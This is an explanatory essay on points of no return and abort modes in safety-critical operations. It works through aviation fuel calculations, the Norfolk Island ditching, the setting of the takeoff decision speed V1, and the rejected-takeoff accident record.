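# Decision speeds, abort modes and points of no return in safety-critical operations

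## What a point of no return is

A point of no return is the last moment at which an operation can be called off and still return to a safe state. After that, a flight crew or surgical team has to carry on or accept some damage. The phrase comes from air navigation, where it meant the point on a long flight beyond which an aircraft no longer had enough fuel to return to the airfield it had left. Most people now use it figuratively, but in several trades people still work out the point beforehand and watch for it.

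A point of no return can arrive gradually, as fuel burns off or the remaining runway shrinks, or with a single act, such as cutting an artery. The fuel case is the easiest to calculate and involves most of the ideas needed for the harder ones.

### The navigator's calculation

The calculation uses three quantities. E is the endurance, the number of hours for which the usable fuel will keep the aircraft flying. O is the groundspeed on the way out and H the groundspeed on the way home; the wind makes them differ. Suppose the aircraft flies out for t hours and then turns round. It has covered a distance of O×t, so the flight home takes O×t/H hours. The latest safe turn comes when the two times add up to the endurance:

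t + O×t/H = E, and therefore t = E×H/(O+H)

An aircraft has an endurance of 10 hours and a groundspeed of 400 knots out and 500 knots home. It reaches the point of no return after 10×500/900, or 5.56 hours, when it has flown 2,222 nautical miles. The flight home takes the remaining 4.44 hours.

The point of no return depends heavily on what counts as endurance. The pilots' reference article *Point of No Return (PNR)* first subtracts the fuel that the aircraft must still have when it arrives back overhead. Albright (2014), a pilot who prefers the name "point of safe return", gives the formula with the total fuel on board, although his own definition requires enough left over for holding, an approach and a landing. If one of the ten hours is reserve, E falls to 9, and the crew must turn at 5.0 hours and 2,000 miles, 33 minutes earlier than if E included the reserve.

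Wind also moves the point of no return. The speeds in the example fit an aircraft that flies at 450 knots through the air and meets a 50-knot headwind on the way out. If the headwind is 100 knots instead, O is 350 and H is 550, and the point of no return falls at 6.11 hours and 2,139 miles, which is later but closer to home. A crew that turned at the original position would need 10.39 hours for the round trip and run out of endurance 23 minutes from home. A crew that turned at the original time would be 1,944 miles out and get back with 55 minutes of endurance left. If the wind swings round so that the aircraft meets a 50-knot headwind in both directions, the point is at 5.0 hours and 2,000 miles, and a crew that turned at either the original position or the original time would run out of endurance more than an hour from home.

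The aviation writer Barry Schiff argued in *Proficient Pilot*, a column published by the American pilots' association AOPA, that the point of no return "has no practical meaning in civil aviation". An airliner that reaches it is usually much closer to its destination than to its departure airport, so the crew would have little reason to turn back. After an engine failure, the crew needs to know the equal-time point, where continuing takes as long as returning. On a 3,000-mile route at the speeds of the first example, that point lies at 1,667 miles. Between there and the point of no return at 2,222 miles, the crew could still return but would reach a runway sooner by continuing.

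Schiff is right about engine failures, but he allows one exception, bad weather ahead, and for some flights the whole problem is the weather. An isolated aerodrome is one that a flight may use without carrying the fuel to go on to another. The UK CAA's *CAT.OP.MPA.246 Meteorological conditions* allows a commander using the isolated-aerodrome procedure to fly past the point of no return only with information that the weather on arrival should be good enough to land. This wording took effect on 30 October 2025. An accident sixteen years earlier shows why the rule is useful.

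### Norfolk Island, 2009

On 18 November 2009 a Westwind business jet with six people on board was flying a patient from Samoa to Norfolk Island, a remote Australian island in the Pacific. The forecast was good. The captain had left with about 7,200 pounds of fuel in tanks that could hold about 8,700. If the island's airport closed, the realistic alternatives were Noumea in New Caledonia and Nadi in Fiji.

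According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report *Fuel planning event, weather-related event and ditching* (2017), the aircraft could have turned for Noumea until about 0844 Coordinated Universal Time, and for Nadi until about 0900 if it could land there at once. But Nadi required arriving aircraft to carry fuel for an hour of holding, which made 0833 the latest time to turn for Nadi.

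At 0802 the captain received a report that the cloud over Norfolk Island had come down to 1,100 feet. That was high enough to land, but too low to plan a flight there without an alternate or holding fuel. At 0830 the weather bureau reported cloud below the landing minimum, but nobody passed this on to the crew. From 0848 to 0900 the crew discussed the next leg, to Melbourne, and entered its route into the navigation system. At 0904 the captain asked for the weather again. The reported conditions were poor but still above the minimum, and he continued. The crew didn't learn until 0928 that the cloud was at 300 feet. After four failed approaches, they ditched in the sea in the dark. All six people on board survived, two with serious injuries.

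Each of the two diversions was an abort mode, which is a prepared way of ending an operation early and safely that is available only during a stated part of it. These two were only loosely prepared, since the captain had no current forecasts for either airport. An operation can have several abort modes, which may expire at different times. Its point of no return is the moment when the last one expires. NASA named the Space Shuttle's abort modes and set the order in which they became available and expired during the climb.

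The time also depends on what has gone wrong. The ATSB distinguishes points of no return for normal flight, engine failure and loss of cabin pressure. The point for loss of pressure generally comes first, because the aircraft must descend to thicker air, where it burns more fuel per mile. "No return" is slightly too strong in all three cases, since a crew just past the point may still reach the alternate and land, but with less than the required fuel reserve.

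In 2014 Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA) required every passenger-carrying transport flight to the country's remote islands to leave with enough fuel to reach an alternate airport. A crew with that fuel can still divert after reaching the island and finding it closed, so the rule in effect moved the point of no return past the destination.

### Two limits, not one

Besides the last moment at which stopping is safe, there is a first moment at which continuing is safe, which the fuel formula leaves out. The two moments do not necessarily coincide.

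A yellow traffic light is a simple example. *VISTA-DZ* (Wei, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a study of how drivers react to yellow lights, describes an analysis that dates from 1960. The analysis compares two distances from the stop line: the shortest in which a car can brake comfortably to a stop, and the longest from which it can clear the junction before the yellow ends. If the clearing distance is shorter than the braking distance, a driver between the two can neither stop comfortably nor clear the junction in time. Traffic engineers call that stretch the dilemma zone.

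In an invented but plausible example, a car approaches a junction at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 3 metres per second squared, so the car travels 20 metres before braking and 67 metres while braking, or 87 metres in all. To clear the junction, the car must get 20 metres past the line. Whether a driver who is too close to stop can do that before the light turns red depends on the length of the yellow.

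| Yellow lasts | Driver can stop from | Driver can clear from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 87 m or more | 60 m or less | A gap from 60 to 87 m, where neither works |
| 5.33 seconds | 87 m or more | 87 m or less | The limits meet |
| 6 seconds | 87 m or more | 100 m or less | An overlap from 87 to 100 m, where either works |

The driver in the gap has made no mistake, and better judgement would not solve the problem. Whoever set the signal could reduce it by lengthening the yellow.

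Helicopter regulators call a gap of this kind "exposure time". CASA's *Performance Class 2 with exposure operations* (2025) defines it as the period in which an engine failure may leave a helicopter unable either to make a safe forced landing or to fly on safely. It can occur during takeoff from a small pad with nowhere suitable to land nearby. Regulators allow it under conditions that include a risk assessment and evidence that the engines are reliable, so that a failure during those seconds is very unlikely.

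Takeoffs in large aircraft show the other two arrangements. The Flight Safety Foundation describes the usual practice of choosing the decision speed, V1, so that stopping and continuing after an engine failure need the same length of runway. The limits for stopping and continuing meet at V1 if the runway is exactly that length, while a longer runway allows a range of speeds at which the aircraft can do either.

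Because there are two limits, a decision can be wrong in two ways. It can be a wrong stop, when continuing was safer, or a wrong go, when stopping was safer. The decision to continue to Norfolk Island after the 0802 report turned out to be a wrong go. Wrong stops get less attention, perhaps because stopping feels like the cautious choice. *Rejected Takeoff*, an article in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, gives burst tyres as a cause of wrong stops. A pilot feels the bang and brakes hard, though often the aircraft would have flown normally. The wheel with the burst tyre brakes poorly, so the aircraft needs more runway than the calculation allowed.

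Some errors of both kinds are probably unavoidable near the limits, because drivers in the same position make different choices, even where only one is safe. Wei and colleagues describe a second definition of the dilemma zone, based on behaviour instead of braking distances. It is the stretch of road where between 10 and 90 per cent of drivers stop. One estimate puts it between 5.5 and 2.5 seconds from the line. For the car in the table, that is 110 to 50 metres, a range that includes every limit listed there.

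### What operators watch instead

Lead time is the time from noticing a problem until the stopping action takes effect. It must be subtracted from the limit, because a problem noticed at the last safe moment to stop is noticed too late. Code7700, a reference site for pilots, gives the example of a Gulfstream business jet that needs 6,000 feet of runway. If the pilot begins to stop two seconds after V1, the aircraft is going about 10 knots faster and needs another 500 feet. Delays are longer over an ocean. On the Norfolk Island flight, the captain asked for the weather at 0756 and heard the important part at 0802. With the same six-minute wait, a crew that meant to decide about Noumea by 0844 would have to ask by 0838.

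The limit is also hard to see. A pilot accelerating down a runway cannot see how much of it the brakes would need, so the pilot watches the speed, and a navigator watches the clock. A surgeon removing a gallbladder looks for a particular arrangement of exposed structures before cutting anything. Each of these is an easily observed stand-in that, under certain assumptions, changes when the true limit is reached. If an assumption is false, the stand-in does not show it.

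In March 2021 a Boeing 737 taking off from Lisbon left the ground just before the end of the runway. SKYbrary reports that both pilots had calculated their takeoff figures for the full length of the runway but then started from an intersection partway along it. Their V1 was therefore wrong for the shorter distance available, and if they had tried to stop at high speed, they would probably have run off the end.

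The Norfolk Island captain had a similar problem with fuel. His instruments showed the engines burning about 1,100 pounds an hour, while the ATSB estimates the true figure at about 1,310. When the investigators repeated his method with his figures, the latest time to turn for Noumea came out at 0852 and for Nadi at 0903, eight and three minutes later than their own results. Those errors are modest, but assuming that he could land at Nadi without delay changed the result by 27 minutes, and no instrument could have shown him whether that assumption was right.

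The point of no return was also hard to calculate in a cockpit. When the alternate lies off the planned route, the pilot also has to account for the wind on the diversion. CASA told the investigators that an average candidate in its examinations spends 15 to 20 minutes on a single point-of-no-return question. Several of the operator's captains could not recall how they did the calculation in flight. The recording of the last two hours contains no discussion of the point of no return.

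Takeoffs come next, because aviation has fixed that limit precisely and investigators have decades of records of pilots who misjudged it. Landings, crewed spaceflight and gallbladder surgery follow, with other stand-ins and less agreement about where the limit lies. After these come the plans of AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of actions on their own. Some of those actions cannot be undone either, and a person asked to approve a plan would want to know beforehand which action is the pivot step, after which the plan must be carried through.

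## How the takeoff decision speed is set

To reject a takeoff, the pilot brakes as hard as possible, closes the throttles and raises the speedbrakes, panels on the wings that reduce lift and so press the wheels onto the runway. This abort mode is available from the start of the roll until the aircraft reaches V1. V1 depends on the aircraft's weight and flap setting, the length and elevation of the runway and the air temperature, so the crew needs a figure for each takeoff.

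The figures come from flight tests the manufacturer carries out before regulators approve a new aircraft type. The rules described here are those of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and European regulators use nearly the same ones.

### Stop distance, go distance and the balanced field

As the FAA explains in its *Pilot Guide to Takeoff Safety*, the takeoff needs a runway at least as long as the longest of these distances:

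- Accelerate-stop distance: the aircraft accelerates from rest, an engine fails or something else goes wrong at least one second before V1, the pilot begins to stop at V1, and the aircraft comes to a halt.
- Engine-out accelerate-go distance: the aircraft accelerates from rest, an engine fails at least one second before V1, and the pilot continues on the remaining engines to a height of 35 feet.
- All-engine go distance: the aircraft goes from rest to a height of 35 feet with every engine working, and the rules add 15 per cent.

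A higher V1 lengthens the accelerate-stop distance because the aircraft has more speed to lose if the pilot stops. It shortens the accelerate-go distance because the engine fails later in the roll, when the aircraft is closer to flying speed. The all-engine distance does not depend on V1.

A hypothetical twin-engine aircraft illustrates the trade-off. It accelerates at 4 knots per second on both engines and 1.5 on one. It lifts off at 160 knots, and on one engine it then travels another 1,600 feet before reaching a height of 35 feet. Its brakes slow it at 0.35 g, or about 6.7 knots per second. The stopping distances include the distance covered in two seconds at V1, an allowance explained below. For simplicity, the engine fails exactly at V1.

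| V1 | Accelerate-stop distance | Accelerate-go distance | Runway needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 knots | 7,090 ft | 9,110 ft | 9,110 ft |
| 145 knots | 7,580 ft | 8,610 ft | 8,610 ft |
| 150 knots | 8,100 ft | 8,090 ft | 8,100 ft |
| 155 knots | 8,630 ft | 7,560 ft | 8,630 ft |

The stop and go distances are equal at a V1 of about 150 knots, where each is 8,100 feet. Engineers call this the balanced field length. Any other V1 would require a longer runway for this aircraft. With both engines running, the aircraft lifts off after 5,400 feet. If it needs another 700 feet to reach a height of 35 feet, the 115 per cent rule requires only about 7,000 feet, so it does not set the runway length.

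An airline cannot lengthen the runway, so in practice it looks for the heaviest weight that the runway allows. That weight is greatest at the balanced V1, the speed where the stop and go limits cross. A different V1 would mean leaving passengers, freight or fuel behind. According to the FAA, crews typically receive the balanced V1.

The engine-out distances usually set the limit for twin-engine aircraft, which lose half their thrust when an engine fails. The 115 per cent rule is more often the limit for four-engine aircraft, which lose only a quarter. Usable ground beyond the runway can let the airline carry more weight. A cleared area over which the aircraft may complete its climb to 35 feet allows a lower V1, and a paved extension on which it may finish stopping allows a higher one. Neither necessarily gives the crew more stopping margin, because the airline may use up the extra length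 by carrying more weight.

V1 has other limits too. The FAA's *AC 25-7D* (2018), a guide to flight testing, explains that the speed at which the engine is assumed to fail must be high enough for the pilot to keep the aircraft straight on the ground afterwards. V1 also cannot exceed the rotation speed, at which the pilot raises the nose to lift off.

### A misleading name

In the current US definition, from the Code of Federal Regulations (2004), V1 is the maximum speed at which the pilot must take the first action, such as braking or reducing thrust, to stop within the accelerate-stop distance. It is also the minimum speed at which the pilot can continue the takeoff after an engine failure and still reach the required height within the takeoff distance.

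A pilot must decide whether to stop before reaching V1. A pilot who starts deciding at V1 will start braking at a higher speed, and if the runway is only just long enough, the aircraft will run off the end. For this reason, the FAA calls the name "decision speed" misleading in its guide for pilots. It also objects to "engine failure recognition speed", because a pilot who first recognises the failure at V1 is also too late to stop.

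Regulators caused much of the confusion about V1. The FAA's *Improved Standards for Determining Rejected Takeoff and Landing Performance* (1998) traces the names to 1957, when the rules called V1 the "critical engine failure speed" and required an allowance for delays without specifying whether it belonged before or after V1. Rules that took effect in 1978 used "takeoff decision speed", which could mean the speed at either the beginning or the end of the pilot's decision. In 1990 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States, asked for a clear definition. The FAA proposed one in 1993 that kept the name "takeoff decision speed". After a commenter objected that V1 was really a "pilot action speed", the FAA agreed and deleted the old name from its rules.

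People kept using the name "decision speed" anyway. *High Time to Redefine V1* (Lacagnina, 2011) lists recent examples in publications from the FAA and from accident investigators in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Dutch investigators used the name in the title of a report that also gave the current definition. Lacagnina blamed the name's continued use on the length of that definition, which is 72 words, and petitioned the FAA to adopt "takeoff action speed" or something similar. Two years later, nobody had commented on his petition. SKYbrary's article on rejected takeoffs also still uses "decision speed".

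Lacagnina suspected that the old name contributes to accidents, but he gave no case of a pilot who stopped late because of it. His alternative, "action speed", describes only the stopping half of the definition, although on nearly every takeoff the pilot reaches V1 and continues. It does make clear that the time for deciding is over, which is the more dangerous point to misunderstand.

Manufacturers could also give pilots the engine failure speed instead of V1, as a commenter on the 1998 rule pointed out they already do for the US military. That speed already includes the time a pilot needs to notice the failure and react, whereas with V1 the pilot has to allow for that time in the last seconds of the roll. The FAA replied that military takeoffs have different margins, and that an aircraft may, for example, lift off at the very end of the runway. That is a good reason not to copy the military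 standards as a whole, but it doesn't settle whether the engine failure speed is easier to use.

### Where the seconds go

In the calculation, the pilot recognizes the engine failure before V1. The engine fails at a speed called VEF, and the aircraft reaches V1 at least one second later, or more if the test pilots took longer to react. During that time the aircraft keeps accelerating, and even the failed engine provides some thrust as it spins down. The FAA has applied the one-second minimum to every turbine-powered transport aircraft since the late 1960s.

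The pilot takes the first stopping action at V1. The manufacturer measures the transition that follows in at least six test stops. Test pilots typically need a second or less from first touching the brakes to having the speedbrakes up, but unlike airline pilots, they know beforehand that they are going to stop. EASA's *CS 25.101 General*, the European rule, therefore requires procedures that crews of average skill can carry out consistently and that include an allowance for delays reasonably expected in service.

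Regulators allow two seconds after V1 and have twice changed how they apply this allowance. Before 1978 they added one second for each of the two actions that normally follow the pilot's first action. From 1978 the manufacturer had to assume that the aircraft kept accelerating for two seconds after V1 before the pilot did anything. In 1998 the FAA replaced this with the distance the aircraft covers in two seconds at a constant V1, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) keeps that method.

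For the invented aircraft at 150 knots, the allowance is 506 feet. This fits the FAA's statement that the published stopping distance is typically 400 to 600 feet longer than the one measured in tests. The 1978 method would have required 626 feet to cover two seconds of acceleration on one engine and the extra braking. The new allowance is 120 feet shorter, close to the average reduction of 150 feet that the FAA expected from the change.

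In return, the FAA made manufacturers calculate stops with fully worn brakes, which added an average of 150 feet for aircraft with typical steel brakes. They also had to supply figures for wet runways, which added an average of 220 feet in those conditions. Pilots and the aviation authorities of Canada and the Netherlands opposed the package unless it also applied to existing aircraft, but the FAA decided not to extend it to them. Some commenters argued that the reaction-time allowances were too short for an average pilot, citing reaction times in past accidents. The FAA disagreed, saying it already adds time to the measured reactions to allow for surprise.

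*The Dutch Need More Time* (2018), an article in the international pilots' magazine InterPilot, describes an earlier campaign for more time by the Dutch airline pilots' association in the 1970s. Under the 1964 definition, the aircraft accelerated to V1 and then braked immediately. The Dutch researchers wanted time to notice a problem before V1 and more time to act on it afterwards. The authorities thought two seconds in total were enough. According to the article, V1 came two seconds after the engine failure, whereas the FAA's minimum is one second.

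The allowance after V1 gives a pilot who has already begun to stop enough runway to finish closing the throttles and raising the speedbrakes, not time to think. Aviation Week's *Rethinking V1* describes a slide on which a training company promised pilots a two-second safety factor at V1. The mistake is easy to understand, especially for aircraft approved under the 1978 rule, because their calculation includes two seconds after V1 in which the pilot does nothing. But a pilot who uses those seconds to think will have no allowance left for a slow transition.

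On aircraft that have them, automatic brakes help with the transition to braking by applying full pressure when the pilot closes the throttles above a set speed, usually 85 to 90 knots. In a simulator study described by the FAA, pilots who used them stopped with more runway left on average, even though most soon overrode them and braked by hand. The 1998 rule does not let manufacturers reduce the two-second allowance on the grounds that a system performs one of the pilot's actions.

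### What the calculation leaves out

Manufacturers are not allowed to count reverse thrust when they calculate the stopping distance on a dry runway, although pilots would normally use it. This usually gives the crew extra margin, which the FAA holds in reserve for conditions worse than those in the tests, such as a more slippery surface or brakes still hot from an earlier stop. For aircraft approved under the 1998 rules, manufacturers may count reverse thrust on a wet runway, because the wet-runway figures already include the weaker braking.

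The wet-runway rules also let an aircraft that continues its takeoff cross the runway end at 15 feet instead of 35. This gives a lower balanced V1, so fewer crews have to stop from high speed on a wet surface. However, the aircraft is lower as it passes over the runway end and any obstacles beyond it.

Most of the other omissions make stopping harder than calculated. The FAA's *Takeoff Safety Training Aid* (1994) warns, in a note to the definition of V1, that the calculation may not cover runway friction or failures other than an engine failure. For example, pieces of a burst tyre can damage the hydraulic system the speedbrakes depend on. On a typical mid-sized twin, raising the speedbrakes five seconds late adds more than 300 feet to the stopping distance, even with reverse thrust from the working engine.

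The runway may differ from the one in the calculation. Airlines typically use a single figure for its slope. The FAA gives the example of a runway that rises at 2 per cent for two-thirds of its length and then falls at 2 per cent. Depending on the method, its average slope ranges from 1.3 per cent uphill to 0.3 per cent downhill. The aircraft accelerates uphill, reaches V1 late, and then has to brake downhill if the crew rejects the takeoff. An aircraft also uses some runway while turning to line up, and in 1998 the FAA chose not to make airlines subtract that length.

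Electronic airspeed displays can lag slightly because they smooth the signal, so an accelerating aircraft may be going faster than the display shows. The FAA tells manufacturers to correct for this lag in the published speeds and distances. The calculation does not allow for a pilot who begins the stop after the decision speed.

### A stop that begins two seconds late

If the invented aircraft is on a runway of exactly the balanced length with both engines running, and the pilot first acts to stop two seconds after V1, the aircraft will overrun the runway. At 4 knots per second, it accelerates from 150 to 158 knots in those two seconds and travels about 520 feet. It then needs about 310 feet more to brake from 158 knots than from 150. In total, it needs about 830 feet more runway than it has, and it crosses the end at about 81 knots.

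The two-second delay moves the whole stop 830 feet further along the runway. In a stop that begins on time, the aircraft is still going at 81 knots when it has 830 feet left to run, so after the delay it reaches the end of the runway at that speed.

With a for the acceleration before the stop, b for the braking and V for the speed at which braking begins, the speed at the runway end is:

√((V² − V1²) × (1 + b/a))

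With a delay of half a second, the aircraft reaches the runway end at 40 knots. A one-second delay raises that speed to 57 knots, and a three-second delay raises it to 100. The speed grows roughly with the square root of the delay, so even a very short delay leaves the aircraft moving fast at the runway end.

The FAA's guide contains a similar curve for a large, heavy jet. It shows how the lowest speed at which the aircraft would cross the runway end depends on how many knots above V1 the pilot begins to stop. As in the example, the pilot uses the whole transition allowance and brakes as hard as possible, without help from reverse thrust. But the curve is for an engine failure, and both engines are running in the example, so the two should not match point by point. The FAA gives 3 to 6 knots per second as the typical range of acceleration near V1. Over that range, the aircraft in the example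 would cross the runway end at between 77 and 89 knots. According to the guide, a delay of a second or two would use several hundred feet of runway. In the example, a one-second delay uses about 410 feet and a two-second delay about 830.

A crew that completed the transition as fast as the test pilots would do better than the curve, because they would save the 506 feet of the allowance, but they would still cross the end of the runway at about 51 knots. Reverse thrust would reduce that speed further. The FAA nevertheless warns that real stops begun at or just after V1 are more likely to end above its curve than below it, especially if the problem is not an engine failure.

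### Calls and rules during the roll

The pilot flying the aircraft checks the airspeed as part of a regular instrument scan, while the other pilot follows it more closely and calls "V1". SKYbrary advises finishing the call as the aircraft reaches V1. If the call takes half a second and begins only at V1, an aircraft gaining 4 knots per second will be 2 knots above V1 when the call ends. The FAA describes a major US airline that requires pilots to finish the call by V1, and also suggests "approaching V1" as an alternative. Automated calls would remove some of the variation between crews.

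An earlier call, which most manufacturers set at 80 or 100 knots, divides the takeoff into a low-speed part and a high-speed part. The pilot who is not flying calls the speed, and the pilot flying must answer promptly. According to SKYbrary, the exchange also confirms that the two airspeed displays agree and that the pilot flying has not become incapacitated.

Below the boundary, crews normally stop for any significant fault or abnormal situation. The aircraft is slow and has plenty of runway left, so an unnecessary stop causes little more than a delay. Between the boundary and V1, they normally stop only for a major problem, such as an engine failure or a fire, or for something the captain considers equally serious. After V1, they should stop only if they have reason to think the aircraft is unsafe or unable to fly. A crew may discover this as late as rotation speed, when the pilot pulls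 back and the nose does not rise. The crew then has to stop, even though the aircraft will probably run off the end of the runway.

The recommended response to a burst tyre depends on the aircraft's speed. The FAA advises pilots to stop promptly if a tyre bursts at fairly low speed. Airbus recommends continuing if a single tyre fails within 20 knots of V1 and there is no sign of other damage, and McDonnell Douglas set the same 20-knot limit for its aircraft in 1991. A crew that continues can return and land with the whole runway available for braking, compared with perhaps as little as 40 per cent of it during the takeoff. If the crew can dump fuel first, the aircraft will also land lighter and slower.

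Many modern aircraft suppress warnings of less serious faults during the high-speed part of the takeoff roll and the first part of the climb. The designers have decided in advance that these faults do not justify a stop, and a warning could distract the pilots or lead them to stop when they should continue. The crew finds out about the fault later, when there is time to deal with it. Because pilots cannot respond to a suppressed warning, this only works if the designers have classified the faults correctly.

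Crews can also agree before takeoff how to handle doubtful cases. In one of the FAA's sample briefings, the pilots agree to continue if they are still unsure about an engine failure at 5 knots below V1. At an acceleration of 4 knots per second, the aircraft reaches that speed 1.25 seconds before V1. The FAA also advises crews not to change their minds once they have begun to stop, but it describes a captain who did. He tried to reject a takeoff and found that one thrust lever had stuck well above idle. The aircraft was light and accelerating very rapidly, so he continued, shut that engine down during the approach and landed safely on the other. The FAA presents this as good judgement in an unusual situation and says that it does not mean to encourage pilots to reverse a stop.

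### Why V1 remains a limit on a long runway

Most aircraft take off below the maximum weight the runway allows, so they have some runway to spare. On an 8,500-foot runway, the hypothetical aircraft could use any V1 from about 147 to 153 knots. A crew using 150 knots could begin to stop slightly late and still halt on the runway, and on a longer runway they could begin even later.

On a runway longer than the takeoff requires, a crew could reject the takeoff after V1, the decision speed, and still stop in time, but they do not know how long after. This true limit can be calculated, but the FAA found that few airlines give it to their pilots. Pilots cannot judge it by looking at the runway ahead. The FAA therefore recommends treating V1 as the limit, however much runway seems to remain, unless the aircraft is unsafe or unable to fly. It adds that most overruns after a rejected takeoff happened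 on runways longer than the aircraft's weight required.

Continuing also leaves more room for error. If an engine fails two seconds before V1, rather than the assumed one second, and the pilot continues, an aircraft at the maximum weight for the runway still crosses the end at 15 to 30 feet instead of 35. With all engines working, it crosses at about 150 feet and 10 to 25 knots faster than it would with one failed. A pilot who stops late at the same weight has no comparable margin.

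On a very long runway, the rule may lead a crew to take a fault into the air that it could easily have dealt with on the ground. The airline can avoid some of these cases by using the spare runway in its planning. With a V1 of 147 knots on the 8,500-foot runway, the invented aircraft would have about 700 feet left after a stop from V1, compared with 400 feet at 150 knots. The lower V1 must still leave enough runway to continue the takeoff after an engine failure.

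More flap can have a similar effect because it lowers the aircraft's takeoff speeds, including V1. In an FAA example, a large twin-engine aircraft weighing 374,200 pounds on an 8,700-foot runway has no spare stopping distance at flap setting 5, 850 feet at setting 15 and 1,000 feet at setting 20. The pilots still have only one V1 to watch for during the takeoff roll. The extra flap uses slightly more fuel and weakens the climb, so the crew has to check that the aircraft can still clear any obstacles.

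## What the rejected-takeoff record shows

The FAA estimates that pilots reject about one takeoff in 3,000. They nearly always stop without trouble. About three-quarters of these stops begin at 80 knots or less and only 2 per cent above 120 knots, or about one in every 150,000 takeoffs. A short-haul pilot who makes 80 departures a month would face a stop from above 120 knots about every 156 years. Pilots therefore get almost no practice at making this decision at high speed outside a simulator, and most evidence on how they make it comes from simulator studies and accident records.

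### Two collections of accidents

In 1989 the FAA and the industry set up a task force on rejected takeoffs after several accidents. Boeing then led development of the *Takeoff Safety Training Aid*, training material for airlines published in 1993. Its guide for pilots, updated to the end of 2003, draws on 97 events since 1959 in which a western-built jet ran off the end of the runway after a rejected takeoff. Of these, 57 were accidents, which killed more than 400 people. The other 40 were serious incidents that would probably have been accidents on more hazardous terrain. The count excludes minor overruns and aircraft that went off the side of the runway after the pilot lost directional control.

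The pilot began to stop above V1 in 55 per cent of the events, according to ICAO's *Takeoff Safety*, a set of training slides from the United Nations aviation agency. The pilot began to stop at or below V1 in 25 per cent, and the speed was unknown in 21 per cent. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.) Excluding the unknown cases, about 69 per cent of the stops began above V1. The crews who began to stop at or below V1 acted in time but still ran off the end, for reasons that include wet runways and slow braking.

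Engine problems prompted 21 per cent of the stops, and wheel or tyre problems another 22 per cent. In more than three-quarters of the accidents the crew still had full takeoff power. The FAA judged 82 per cent of the events avoidable. In 52 per cent the aircraft could have continued and landed safely, in 15 per cent better preflight preparation would have prevented the overrun, and in another 15 per cent the crew could have stopped with better technique. The guide does not show how many of the 52 per cent were also among the 55 per cent who stopped above V1. The two groups may differ, because a pilot can stop below V1 for a harmless fault, or above it because the nose will not rise.

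For *Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?*, Van Es (2010) searched the database of the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory (NLR) for accidents and serious incidents between 1980 and 2008 in which the pilot began to stop after V1. Van Es found 135, and in 90 per cent of them the aircraft did not stop on the runway. The sample covers jets and turboprops of at least 5,500 kilograms in commercial use worldwide, so it includes many smaller aircraft that the training aid leaves out.

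The two collections overlap. A large western jet that overran after a late stop between 1980 and 2003 probably appears in both, so their agreement on some points is weaker evidence than agreement between independent collections would be. They also cover only some kinds of takeoff overrun. Van Es (2010) examined all kinds in *A Study of Runway Excursions from a European Perspective* and found a stop after V1 among the causes in 30 per cent of the European cases and 44 per cent of those elsewhere, a difference that was not statistically significant.

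### Before and after the training aid

Van Es wanted to know whether the training aid had worked, and so compared the years up to 1993 with the years after. The study judged 51 per cent of the decisions to stop wrong in the earlier period and 44 per cent in the later one. That looks like a modest improvement, but van Es could not classify every decision, and the unclassified share grew from 16 to 24 per cent. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of events:

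| Decision to stop | 1980–1993 | 1994–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 32 | 32 |
| Right | 21 | 23 |
| Unknown | 10 | 17 |
| Total | 63 | 72 |

Without the unknown cases, 60 per cent of the decisions were wrong before the training aid and 58 per cent after it. Nearly all of the apparent improvement comes from the seven extra events that van Es could not classify.

With only 53 and 55 classified decisions, chance alone could move the difference by almost 20 percentage points in either direction. The training aid may have improved decisions substantially without the study detecting it, or decisions may have become worse.

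Over the same period, the rate of these accidents and serious incidents per takeoff fell by 25 per cent. Van Es found no clear proof that the training aid was responsible, and also listed other possible causes, including more reliable engines, better tyres, better maintenance and the suppression of minor warnings. The counts in the table give some support to van Es's caution about the training aid. The number of events rose from 63 to 72 while the rate fell by a quarter, so the number of takeoffs must have grown by about half. Per takeoff, stops that van Es judged wrong fell by about 34 per cent, and stops judged right by about 28 per cent. If crews had mainly become better at telling harmless faults from dangerous ones, the wrong stops should have fallen much further than the right ones, whereas fewer faults would have reduced both.

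The FAA's collection also suggests a falling rate. The first edition listed 74 events up to 1990 and the updated guide lists 97, so at most about 23 were added over the next 13 years, fewer than two a year. At the average rate since 1959, the FAA would have expected about four in a typical recent year. But the steepest fall came long before the training aid. A Boeing analysis that American accident investigators cited in 1990 shows that the overrun rate dropped considerably from the early 1960s and then stayed fairly steady through the 1980s.

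Many of the crews in the later NLR sample may never have used the training aid. All the large American airlines adopted it within a few years, while other airlines adopted parts of it, mostly through the big aircraft manufacturers. Van Es suspected that turboprop operators had often not adopted it, and a very brief survey suggested that European airline pilots no longer knew it well. A worldwide average could therefore hide an improvement at the airlines that taught the material. The training aid reports that major airlines with their own programmes already had significantly fewer unnecessary high-speed stops, but it gives no figures. Comparing airlines that used the aid with airlines that did not would have been a better test than comparing two periods.

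### Why these percentages are not error rates

Neither collection shows that pilots get this decision wrong about half the time, because each includes only events that ended badly or nearly did. The FAA acknowledges that when a tyre bursts near V1 and the crew continues and lands normally, people outside the airline rarely hear about it.

A hypothetical example shows how much accident records can overstate the rate of wrong decisions. Suppose 1,000 crews have a fault near V1 in an aircraft that can still fly. 990 continue and land safely. The other 10 stop, and 5 of them overrun. Another 20 crews have an aircraft that cannot fly. All 20 stop, and 5 overrun. Half of the 10 overruns in the accident file followed a wrong decision, but only 10 of the 1,020 crews, or about 1 per cent, decided wrongly.

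Wrong decisions to stop can also be missing from the record. In 2010 the first officer of a Boeing 737 at Eindhoven pulled back the thrust levers after the captain had called V1 and "rotate". According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the aircraft stopped 500 metres before the end of the runway without damage. A collection of overruns would exclude this case, whether or not the decision was right. Similarly, the NLR figure of 90 per cent is not the chance of overrunning after a late stop, because crews who stopped late with runway to spare would mostly not have had an accident or serious incident.

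The FAA's figures allow a rough estimate of how often high-speed stops, as a group, end in a serious overrun. The FAA puts the number of rejected takeoffs up to 2003 at 143,000, and 2 per cent of those, or about 2,860, began above 120 knots. If all 97 serious overruns came from that group, 3.4 per cent of the high-speed stops ended in one. This is the highest rate the figures allow, because some of the 97 may have begun at lower speeds.

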